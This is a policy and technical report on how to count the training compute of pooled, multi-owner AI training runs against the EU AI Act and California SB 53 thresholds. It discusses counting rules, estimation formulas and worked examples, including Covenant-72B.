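# Counting Pooled Training Compute Against Legal Thresholds for AI Models

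## Compute thresholds and training runs with many owners

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law or official guidance, above which a regulator presumes that an AI model carries serious risk or places duties on its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets one at 10^26. Both are easiest to apply to a company that owns or rents its chips, plans a training run well ahead and keeps the logs. A few projects now train a single model on hardware that many independent owners lend and connect over the internet. In this report, such training is a pooled run, each of these owners is a contributor, and whoever designs, starts or directs the run, if anyone does, is its coordinator.

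### What the thresholds count

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training passes text through the model, measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" is a way computers store numbers with a fractional part). Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

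FLOP is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s is a speed, operations per second, and people often confuse the two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines the FLOPs in American bills as operations per second, which would make the thresholds a test of hardware speed. The difference matters for pooled hardware. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), the volunteer computing project Folding@home gathered about 280,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that also trains most AI models) at its peak and passed 10^18 FLOP/s. That speed alone crosses no legal threshold, but sustained for 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, it would add up to 10^25 FLOP. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the raw figure to AI because training is a very different workload, so the 116 days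 should not be read as a forecast.

The European Commission uses training compute as a stand-in for capability because it concluded that it could not write a precise list of what a general-purpose model must be able to do. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The Commission still calls it an imperfect proxy. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes a similar case and adds that outsiders can verify the figure. It concludes that a threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve evaluation, and should not by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take.

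The other attraction of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out its total before the model exists, because it has to reserve chips before a large run begins. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts. This reasoning depends on a single planner. If strangers can join and leave a run at will, nobody has reserved the chips, and an early estimate is a guess about how many people will take part.

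### The numbers in force

| Training compute | Source of the number | Legal effect | Main duties that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | Indicative sign of a general-purpose AI model | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Presumption of systemic risk | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
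| More than 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 | Part of the definition of a frontier model | A transparency report at release, incident reports; more for companies with revenue above $500 million |

The three numbers differ in legal force as well as in size. The 10^23 figure has the least force. It comes from guidelines that do not bind the courts, and it applies only to models that generate language or turn text into images or video. Even a model trained with more compute than this may not count as general-purpose. One of the European Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can also count as general-purpose.

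The AI Act itself sets the 10^25 figure. A model above it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk. The provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name) may contest the presumption, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk. Pooled projects often aim to release a free, open model, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties only while the model stays out of the systemic-risk class.

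The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", whether or not it proves dangerous. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model, or who has started training one with the intention of using that much compute. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic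 risk, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

CSIS traces the high thresholds in American state bills to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023. The order has since been repealed, and states have legislated without a federal framework. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use 10^26, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

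Both the EU and the California thresholds still stand in December 2026, though the EU's has been under more pressure. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had made no commitment. The EU then amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package but did not change the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the Act as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25. The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, without a new law. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to enforce the duties with fines, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

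California's figure is harder to change. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, still listed SB 53 as current law on 17 November. A week earlier, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that choosing which companies to cover was among the early decisions in implementing the law.

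### How a pooled run works

Inside a data centre, developers commonly spread training over many chips by *data parallelism*: several copies of the model train at once on different portions of the data, and the copies synchronise constantly so that they remain one model. Constant synchronisation needs an extremely fast network. Pooled runs keep the copies and cut the synchronisation. One round goes like this:

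1. Every contributor starts from the same copy of the model and takes its own portion of the training data.
2. Each contributor trains its copy locally for many steps, without exchanging anything with the others. The copies drift apart.
3. Each contributor subtracts the parameters it started with from the parameters it now has. The difference is its update. It compresses the update, for instance by storing each number in fewer bits or by keeping only the largest changes, and sends it off.
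4. A server, or the contributors' own machines working together, average the updates and apply the result to the shared model.
5. Every contributor receives the new shared model, and the next round begins.

In symbols, let $\theta$ be the shared parameters at the start of a round and $\theta_k$ the parameters that contributor $k$ ends up with. With $K$ contributors, the new shared model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\theta_k - \theta)$$

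where $\eta$ sets how far to move. If $\eta = 1$ and compression loses nothing, this is just the average of the $K$ copies. (Working systems often add momentum, which carries part of the previous round's change into the next one.)

Kryś and colleagues report that such low-communication methods reduce the intensity of synchronisation, often by as much as a factor of 500, so that typical internet connections can handle it. In the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, contributors on different continents synchronised only once every 38 minutes. However, each contributor, or each cluster that acts as one, must have room for a whole copy of the model. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues considered it an open question whether similar reductions were possible for methods that split a single copy across machines.

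The method reduces communication but not arithmetic, and Kryś and colleagues say explicitly that low-communication training does not mean a model needs less compute. The averaging adds almost nothing to the total. It takes a few operations per parameter per contributor in each round, whereas training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, and a round can cover millions of tokens. Leaving aside updates that the run throws away, the compute of a pooled run is therefore very nearly the sum of what the contributors did on their own machines. In a hypothetical run where 100 contributors each perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the model uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold, although each contributor performs only one-fiftieth of the threshold amount.

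### Who owns the hardware and who directs the run

Writers on AI policy often use "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms, but Kryś and colleagues propose distinguishing them. In *distributed training*, one central entity coordinates a run across several distant sites. The usual reason is electricity. The largest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and that much power can be easier to find in several places than in one. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. *Decentralised training* uses hardware that a community provides and has no central coordinating entity. Distributed training poses little difficulty for a threshold law, because a company that trains across five of its own data centres still holds the records for all of them.

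The definition of decentralised training combines who owns the hardware with who directs the run, but one organisation can direct a run on hardware that many others own. Kryś and colleagues class INTELLECT-1 as decentralised because many parties in many places supplied its compute, yet Prime Intellect organised the run, and they also write that no training protocol had so far become fully decentralised. They distinguish *algorithmic* centralisation, where synchronisation passes through one server, from *operational* centralisation, where some organisation tells the machines what to do and monitors them. A run without a central server can still have such an organisation. When many parties own the hardware, a regulator will find the total compute laborious to add up, and when nobody directs the run, there may be nobody to ask for that total. It is therefore more useful to sort pooled runs by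 how much control a coordinator has.

INTELLECT-1 is an *approved-contributor run*, in which a coordinator admits each contributor. The coordinator knows who took part and could in principle record every contributor's hardware and hours.

Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model, was trained in an *open-entry run*, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Its developers call it permissionless. Strangers may send worthless or malicious updates to such a run, a problem that requiring approval mostly avoids. Open-entry runs therefore rely on validators, participants that score incoming updates and decide which ones enter the shared model. An open-entry run can still have someone in charge, since somebody chose the architecture and data, wrote the software and started the run.

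A *coordinator-free run* would be one that no identifiable party directs, and so far it is hypothetical. In the design sketched by Kryś and colleagues, machines would form a peer-to-peer network and assign tasks among themselves. New machines would join without anyone's approval, and the others would check cryptographic proofs that they had done real work. If a machine dropped out, the network would reorganise and continue. The case is worth considering because some developers have made full decentralisation a stated goal. It differs from open entry, where an outsider can usually find a project team.

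All three kinds raise the same three questions, which are easy to confuse: how much compute the model used, whose compute it was, and how an outsider could confirm either answer. Suppose the coordinator of the invented run of 100 contributors announces a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU line. The model actually used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that total would be the same if a single company had owned every chip. The compute belonged to 100 owners, none of whom did anything remarkable alone, and a regulator who knows their names still does not know which of them, if any, had a duty to report. Each contributor can vouch for its own machines, and the coordinator can vouch for whatever it chose to record, so someone who doubts the announced total needs evidence that does not depend on the coordinator's word.

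## Deciding which computation counts towards the model

Both laws count computation per model. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the presumption of systemic risk depends on "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", where "its" refers to the model. The California Legislature defined a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Neither definition depends on who owns the chips or where they are, so shared ownership does not by itself lower the total.

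A rule can apply to hardware instead. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by four outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). (The Centre for the Governance of AI paper with the same main title is a separate work.) Owners who each had one small cluster would never trigger such a rule, however much training they did together.

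The contributors' copies drift apart during each round, but treating each copy as a separate model does not keep its total small under the European rules. Each copy starts every round from the shared parameters, also called weights, and the European Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights that a model starts from. Suppose the invented run of 100 contributors and 2 × 10^25 FLOP lasts for 200 equal rounds. In the last round, each copy's total already includes the compute of the previous 199, or 1.99 × 10^25 FLOP.

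SB 53 refers to a person's own computing power only where it defines the frontier developer. That definition affects who must report, but it doesn't change the model's compute total.

### What the European guidelines count

The European Commission set out its counting rules in Annex A.1 of the July 2025 guidelines and intends to base its enforcement on them. (The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives 18 July 2026 as the date of guidelines on the same subject. That may be a slip for 2025 or may refer to a revised text, so anyone with a live case should look for a newer version.)

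In the annex, "training compute" has two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, including one that a provider is testing against the 10^23 figure, it means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. That covers the forward pass, which runs text through the model, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. For the 10^25 test, training compute means the cumulative amount, which also includes work that does not update parameters.

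The choice of measure can determine whether a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Suppose a pooled project uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on training steps and 3 × 10^24 FLOP on generating private training text for the model. The narrow measure counts only the 8 × 10^24 FLOP used on training steps, while the cumulative measure counts all 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough for the presumption to apply.

The cumulative measure is based on recital 111, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the AI Act. The recital covers computation across activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training (the first and largest stage), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (later training for particular purposes). The European Commission considered a complete list unfeasible, so it adopted a general rule that providers should count all compute that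 contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This rule depends on the compute's actual contribution rather than its intended purpose, which is the recital's test. The two tests will usually give the same result within a single company, but they can differ in a pooled run, where a contributor may do work in good faith that never reaches the model.

The annex then gives specific rules, which for the 10^25 test come to this:

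| Computation | Counts? | Scope of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps that update the model | Yes | Also counts towards 10^23 |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes | Includes samples that the project discarded |
| Training any weights that the project merged, averaged or started from | Yes | No exception for weights that someone else trained |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | Such data may be indistinguishable from other public data |
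| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | Only if purely diagnostic |
| Exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments | No | Only if the model benefits solely through lessons that people learned |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that grade answers | No | Applies even if the auxiliary model is the model itself |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | Applies even if the parent is the model itself |
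| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | No condition attached |

The Commission warns that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

Compute used to generate discarded data seems to count only if the discarding was part of selecting what the model learned from. If a project generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100, reasoning that the project needed all 100 to get the 10. But if a data-generation experiment fails and the researchers throw away the results, none of that compute counts.

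The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* favours excluding the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because the data keeps its value for training other models and auditors can hardly tell which model produced it. Filtering also makes the compute per sample vary widely. Keeping the best 1% of the output takes ten times as much compute per surviving sample as keeping the best 10%. The paper concedes that recital 111 names synthetic data generation as compute that counts, and the Commission's rule is closer to the recital than to the paper's position.

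Inherited weights can dominate a total. The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* puts the pre-training of Llama 3 405B, an openly released model from Meta, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A pooled project that downloads those weights and trains them further therefore begins at almost four times the EU threshold, before any contributor has switched on a machine. (A separate rule, based on how much compute the project adds, decides whether it becomes the provider of the result.)

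In distillation, a new model learns to imitate a parent model's outputs without taking over its weights. If the same project distilled Llama 3 405B, it would not count the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train that model. It would count its own training and, if it kept the parent's outputs private, probably also the forward passes that generated them. Including those passes is an inference from the rule on synthetic data, but the JRC's experts also count running the parent, and not training it, when the parent does not change during the process.

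*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, gives a different reading of the guidelines, in which the general-purpose test includes the original model's compute, so a distilled version of a general-purpose model is still general-purpose. This reading has some support when one provider makes both models, because the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle and mentions distillation in that context. For the 10^25 sum, though, the annex explicitly excludes the compute used to train the original model, and it is safer to follow that specific rule.

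The exclusion for recomputed activations may matter for pooled hardware. Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so some software deletes them and calculates them again when the backward pass needs them. The forward pass accounts for roughly two of the six operations per parameter per token, so repeating all of it adds about a third to the hardware's work. The Commission does not require providers to count this repeated work. Contributors with little memory have the most reason to recompute activations, so a total based on their machines' activity could be too high unless the coordinator corrects for it.

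Pooled projects may also run small trials to test the network before the main run. These fall under exploratory research if the team keeps only the findings. If the team starts the main run from a trial's weights, the compute used in that trial counts towards the model.

### California's shorter rule

SB 53 requires the compute total to include the model's first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. (Reinforcement learning is training in which the model produces answers and software adjusts it to favor those that score well.) The Future of Privacy Forum reads this as a cumulative total of initial training plus later changes.

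Under the statute's wording, a project that builds on someone else's model most likely has to count the original training run, because the sentence has no exception for a run by another developer. Later training by unrelated people does not count, because the total covers only modifications that "the developer" applies.

The California Legislature did not mention synthetic data, merged weights, distillation or evaluations in SB 53. What the total "shall include" may be only a minimum, so the compute used to generate private synthetic data for pre-training could count or not. The compute used to train a distillation parent probably doesn't count, because the project neither trains the parent as part of its own run nor modifies it. SB 53 also lacks the EU's test of whether the compute contributed to anything, so computing "for the original training run" could cover everything the run consumed,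 including waste. The SB 53 total may therefore include less compute than the EU total from before training starts, and more from after it starts.

The state may still clarify this. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

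### Rejected and repeated work

Annex A.1 and SB 53 contain no rules written for pooled runs, so in all but the plainest cases the answers are inferences, some much firmer than others. A coordinator should record which reading it adopted, because a provider that notifies the Commission has to describe how it estimated the total. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

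The computation used to produce accepted updates clearly counts. The European Commission expressly counts the training behind weights that a project combines by "model weight averaging", and a pooled run produces each new shared model by averaging the contributors' copies. The Commission may have been thinking of finished models, but its wording covers this case too. The training also contributes directly to parameter updates, which is a separate reason to count it.

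When a validator *rejects* an update, the contributor's work changes nothing in the shared model. It should therefore not count towards 10^23. For the 10^25 test, the reason for the rejection probably matters:

- A validator may throw out an update because it is worthless or malicious. The work contributed nothing to the model's capabilities, so the general rule leaves it out.
- A validator may receive 100 sound updates and admit only the 10 that help most. This closely resembles generating 100 samples and keeping 10, and by analogy all 100 should count.
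- A sound update may simply arrive too late. Nobody compared it with anything, so it looks more like waste than selection. However, the contributor did intend to improve the model, and a regulator who stressed the wording of recital 111 could include it.

The analogy behind the second answer can be challenged, because the JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* would exclude compute spent on discarded branches of training, and an update that loses a ranking is arguably a very short discarded branch. But the experts had experiments in mind, whose benefit is general knowledge. In a ranking, the comparison itself determines what the model becomes. Counting the compute spent on losing updates is therefore the better reading, though far from certain.

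Suppose contributors perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total and validators reject a quarter of it, half as junk and half because other updates ranked higher. The accepted work comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Adding the outranked updates brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, which is above it. A coordinator who never recorded the reasons for rejection could not tell whether the model exceeds the threshold. Under SB 53's wording, the whole 1.2 × 10^25 would probably count, except perhaps the work of saboteurs, since their computing was not really "for" the training run.

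To catch cheats, a project may give the same portion of data and the same starting weights to several contributors and compare their results. If it then uses one result and discards the matching ones, the repeated work is a check on honesty and fits the exclusion for purely diagnostic processes fairly well. The exclusion for recomputed activations supports the same reading, since it also covers arithmetic repeated for practical reasons. On this reading, if three contributors perform every piece of work and their machines perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP altogether, the model's total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. California's SB 53 has no diagnostic exclusion, so the larger figure is the more cautious one there.

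However, every repeat counts if the project averages the repeated results and they differ, for instance because of random choices during training, since each repeat then contributes to the update. A useful test is whether the shared model would have been different without the extra work.

Each pass over the same data counts as new work. In one of the European Commission's example calculations, a model with 2.6 billion parameters is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times. The Commission counts all of the passes, about 10 trillion tokens, because the model had changed before each repeat. Likewise, if two contributors train on the same text in different rounds, the computation from both counts.

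### Scoring passes and text from volunteers

To score an update, a validator may run the model on test text with and without it. These forward passes update no parameters, so they do not count towards the 10^23 threshold. For the 10^25 threshold, they look like evaluations, which the European Commission excludes, but the exclusion covers only purely diagnostic processes. Scoring is not purely diagnostic if it is used to decide whether an update enters the model or how much weight the update gets. The cautious reading is therefore to count passes used for such decisions, and to leave out those used only to monitor the run or to pay contributors.

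The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* would count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Scores depend on that state, but they filter updates rather than serve as training material, so they fit the second condition only loosely. The paper would also let providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. The Commission's guidelines have no such exemption, though they allow some error in the estimate.

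The amounts can be large enough to matter. Suppose a validator scores updates by running two forward passes over test text equal to 5% of the tokens that contributors train on. A forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, so this adds about 3% to the run's computation. Ten validators doing this independently would add about a third.

The computation that volunteers use to generate text for reinforcement learning is a clearer case. A project can have volunteers with modest machines produce the answers while others do the training steps. Although the volunteers producing answers never send an update, the Commission counts the forward passes that generate non-public synthetic data, including those for discarded answers. The JRC's experts also include reinforcement learning loops in which the model's own outputs determine its next training data.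 SB 53 explicitly names reinforcement learning, and the computation used to generate answers most likely counts there too because it is central to the method.

Generating training data can take more computation than training on it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six, so a project that keeps one answer in ten uses over three times as much computation to generate answers as to train on the ones it keeps. The ratio was much higher for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it, according to the JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds*. A coordinator who counts only the computation of contributors who send updates could therefore miss most of the total.

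An open project that publishes all the text it generated could fall within the wording of the exclusion for publicly accessible synthetic data. But the European Commission's reason for the exclusion is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data, and this does not apply to a project that generated the text itself and knows how much compute that took. The guidelines also do not specify when the data must become public. A project that would be under 10^25 only because it published its own training text should ask the AI Office before relying on the exclusion.

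### Merged models and split projects

Contributors may also train several models separately and combine them at the end. Suppose a community trains a base model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Four groups then each spend 2 × 10^24 FLOP training a copy further in one subject, and the project merges the four results. The European Commission's rule explicitly includes the compute behind combined weights, but it does not specify how to count a base that the models share. Adding up the four models' totals gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which counts the base four times. The JRC's experts would count the base once and then add each group's work, which gives 1.2 × 10^25. This is surely the right sum, because nobody performed the base's operations more than once. Either way, the merged model is above the EU line, while each group's model, at 6 × 10^24, is below it.

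The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* cautions that the combined total tends to overstate what a merged model can do, because merging usually brings diminishing returns. If a project uses existing models as the starting parts of a *mixture of experts* (a model that activates only some of its sections for each input), the paper would count only the largest part, which is 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the invented project. It acknowledges that developers could use this rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission made no such exception, and its wording on "integrating" existing weights supports counting the full 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

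If the project keeps the four models separate and sends each question to the most suitable one, it has not combined any weights. The JRC's experts would not add the models' compute totals in that case, and the Commission's rule on merging does not apply. It is unclear how SB 53 treats even a true merger. Merging may be a "material modification", but the sentence containing that term refers to one preceding foundation model, and here there are four.

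Contributors may also train a model together and then split over its direction. If they use 7 × 10^24 FLOP together, and one group then continues for 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the other for 2 × 10^24, the European rule gives the first version 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the second 9 × 10^24. Both totals include the shared training because both versions inherit its weights. Each total counts that training only once, so this is not double counting. SB 53 should work the same way, with the shared training as the original run and each group's own training as its modification.

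These figures assume that independent groups developed the two versions. If a single provider develops both, the total may differ, because the European Commission treats everything that a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of one lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models". Read literally, this would make the two versions one model with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the smaller version would no longer fall below the threshold. That reading may be too broad, since the Commission probably had successive stages in mind and not rival versions. If the provider abandons one version and uses none of its weights or data, the computation spent separately on that version should not count towards the other's total, because it was a discarded experiment. If the provider later merges the two, all 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP count.

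## Adding up operations from many contributors

Once a coordinator has settled which computation counts, they still have to estimate the total done over months on other people's machines. The European Commission accepts any reasonable estimation method and describes two in its guidelines. The hardware method uses the chips and how long they ran, while the architecture method uses the model's size and the amount of text it trained on. A company that trains on its own chips has the records for both, so it matters little which one it uses. In a pooled run, the hardware method requires a record from every contributor, but the architecture method works without anyone knowing what hardware was used or who owned it.

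### The hardware method

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

$C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of chips, and $L$ is how long they ran, in seconds. $H$ is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, which the manufacturer publishes. $U$ is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chip achieves in training.

One of the European Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, a data-centre chip from NVIDIA. The Commission uses a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s (one TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s) and assumes 50% utilisation. Multiplying the hours by 3,600 to get seconds, and then by the speed and the utilisation, gives about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. (The Commission prints 6.5.)

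Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish, so they never sustain their peak speed. The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes how the research institute fills its database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% for large distributed runs.

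### The architecture method

For most language models, a much shorter formula works:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

$P$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens, where a token counts again each time the model trains on it.

The factor of 6 counts the operations for one parameter and one token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass takes about four. Two carry the error back to the previous layer, and two calculate how the parameter should change and add the result to the total for the batch. If contributors train only a small add-on and freeze the rest of the model, the chips skip those last two operations for the frozen parameters, so their factor is 4.

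Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. Epoch AI counts that instruction as two operations, to match how manufacturers usually quote chip speeds. A coordinator whose software counts it as one operation will report half the true total.

The formula assumes a *dense* model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the unused ones add no operations, so $P$ should be the number of *active* parameters, as both Epoch AI and the JRC's experts recommend. This choice can decide whether a threshold applies. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active for each token, on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the Commission's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models. Counting all 100 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^23,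 which is above it.

The formula also leaves out part of the work of *attention*, the mechanism that compares each token with the ones before it. This part grows with the length of the text but is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, the JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. The missing fraction is roughly the context length (the number of tokens the model reads at once) divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside it). The European Commission's footnote on when the formula is safe compares the context length with the number of parameters instead, a test that practically any language model would pass. This looks like a mistake, and a project that trains on very long texts should compare the context length with the width.

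### What the coordinator needs to know

The coordinator of a pooled run fixes $P$ when it designs the model and can log $D$ as the run proceeds. Each update comes from a known number of training steps on batches of a known size, so the token count for a round is the number of contributors times the tokens each one processed. The coordinator doesn't need to know which chips a contributor used, how many, or for how long.

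This also makes it easier to estimate the total before the run starts. An open-entry run cannot reserve chips, but it can set a target number of tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that when participation was too low for their original schedule, they lengthened it to reach the planned number of tokens. Low participation made the run longer but left its training compute about the same.

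Experts disagree about which method is better. The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends the hardware method to regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require developers to reveal their model's design. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture whenever it has enough information, because hardware estimates usually rest on an assumed utilisation. For pooled runs, Epoch AI's preference seems right. Keeping the design secret matters little to a project that publishes its model. The JRC's experts also say that the hardware method captures all the computation only if it runs on hardware the developer directly controls, which is rarely true of a pooled run.

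In the architecture method, $6PD$ covers only the training steps whose tokens the coordinator put into $D$. Rejected updates, text generation and the scoring of updates need separate token counts, with the last two counted at two operations per parameter per token. A hardware record would include all this work automatically, but it would also include work that the European rules exclude, and the coordinator could not separate the two afterwards.

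### An invented ledger

Suppose several companies lend 160 H100s to a training run for 60 days, and hobbyists lend 2,000 consumer graphics cards for 30 days. The consumer cards' peak speed and both utilisation figures are assumptions for this example.

| Group | Chips | Time | Peak speed per chip | Utilisation | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 160 | 60 days (5.184 × 10^6 s) | 989 TFLOP/s | 40% | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
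| Consumer cards | 2,000 | 30 days (2.592 × 10^6 s) | 165 TFLOP/s | 20% | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Total | 2,160 | | | | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP |

The total is 5% of the EU's 10^25 threshold and 0.5% of California's 10^26 threshold. The hobbyists supply 86% of the chip-days (one chip running for one day) but only about a third of the compute, so the total can't be estimated well from the number of participants or machines.

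To fill in this table, the coordinator needs the chip type, running time and utilisation for every contributor, or at least for every group of similar contributors. If the hobbyists never reported their hours, the coordinator would have only the first row and would miss a third of the total. With the architecture method, the coordinator would need only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For a dense model with 50 billion parameters trained on 1.67 trillion tokens, this method also gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

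### Covenant-72B by the architecture method

Covenant-72B, the model from the open-entry run mentioned earlier, is a good real case because its developers published both numbers. It is a dense model with about 72.7 billion parameters, and Lidin and colleagues trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (72.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

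That is 4.8% of 10^25 FLOP. The attention correction adds only about 2%, because the model has a width of 8,192 and was trained with a context of 2,048 tokens. The developers then fine-tuned the model on another 14.8 billion tokens to produce a chat version, which added 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or a little over 1%.

The run's settings give another estimate of the token count. In each round, a contributor took 30 training steps, each on 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 11.8 million tokens. On average, 16.9 contributors' updates entered the model in each round, and the last checkpoint came at round 6,190. Multiplying these gives 1.23 trillion tokens, about 12% more than the reported 1.1 trillion. This close match suggests that the reported figure covers only accepted work, since counting all of the 24.4 contributors who submitted updates in an average round would give nearly 1.8 trillion tokens.

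The estimate of 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP covers only the accepted work. If every active contributor did a full round of training, the submitted work would total about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 44% more. How much of the difference belongs in the EU total depends on why the validator left those updates out. Lidin and colleagues give several reasons, including failed checks and low quality. They also capped the number of contributors per round at 20, so some sound updates may have been left out because they ranked too low. Both totals are far below 10^25 FLOP, so the answer does not matter for this model.

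### Common errors

Mistakes in the hardware method can be large. Applied to the invented ledger, whose correct total is 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, some likely ones have these effects:

| Mistake | Resulting total | Compared with the correct total |
|---|---|---|
| Using peak speed as if the chips achieved it | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.4 times |
| Using the H100's 8-bit speed for 16-bit training | 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.7 times |
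| Assuming that all 2,160 chips ran for 60 days | 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.3 times |
| Listing half of the H100s twice | 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.3 times |
| Multiplying overall averages for speed, time and utilisation | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.6 times |

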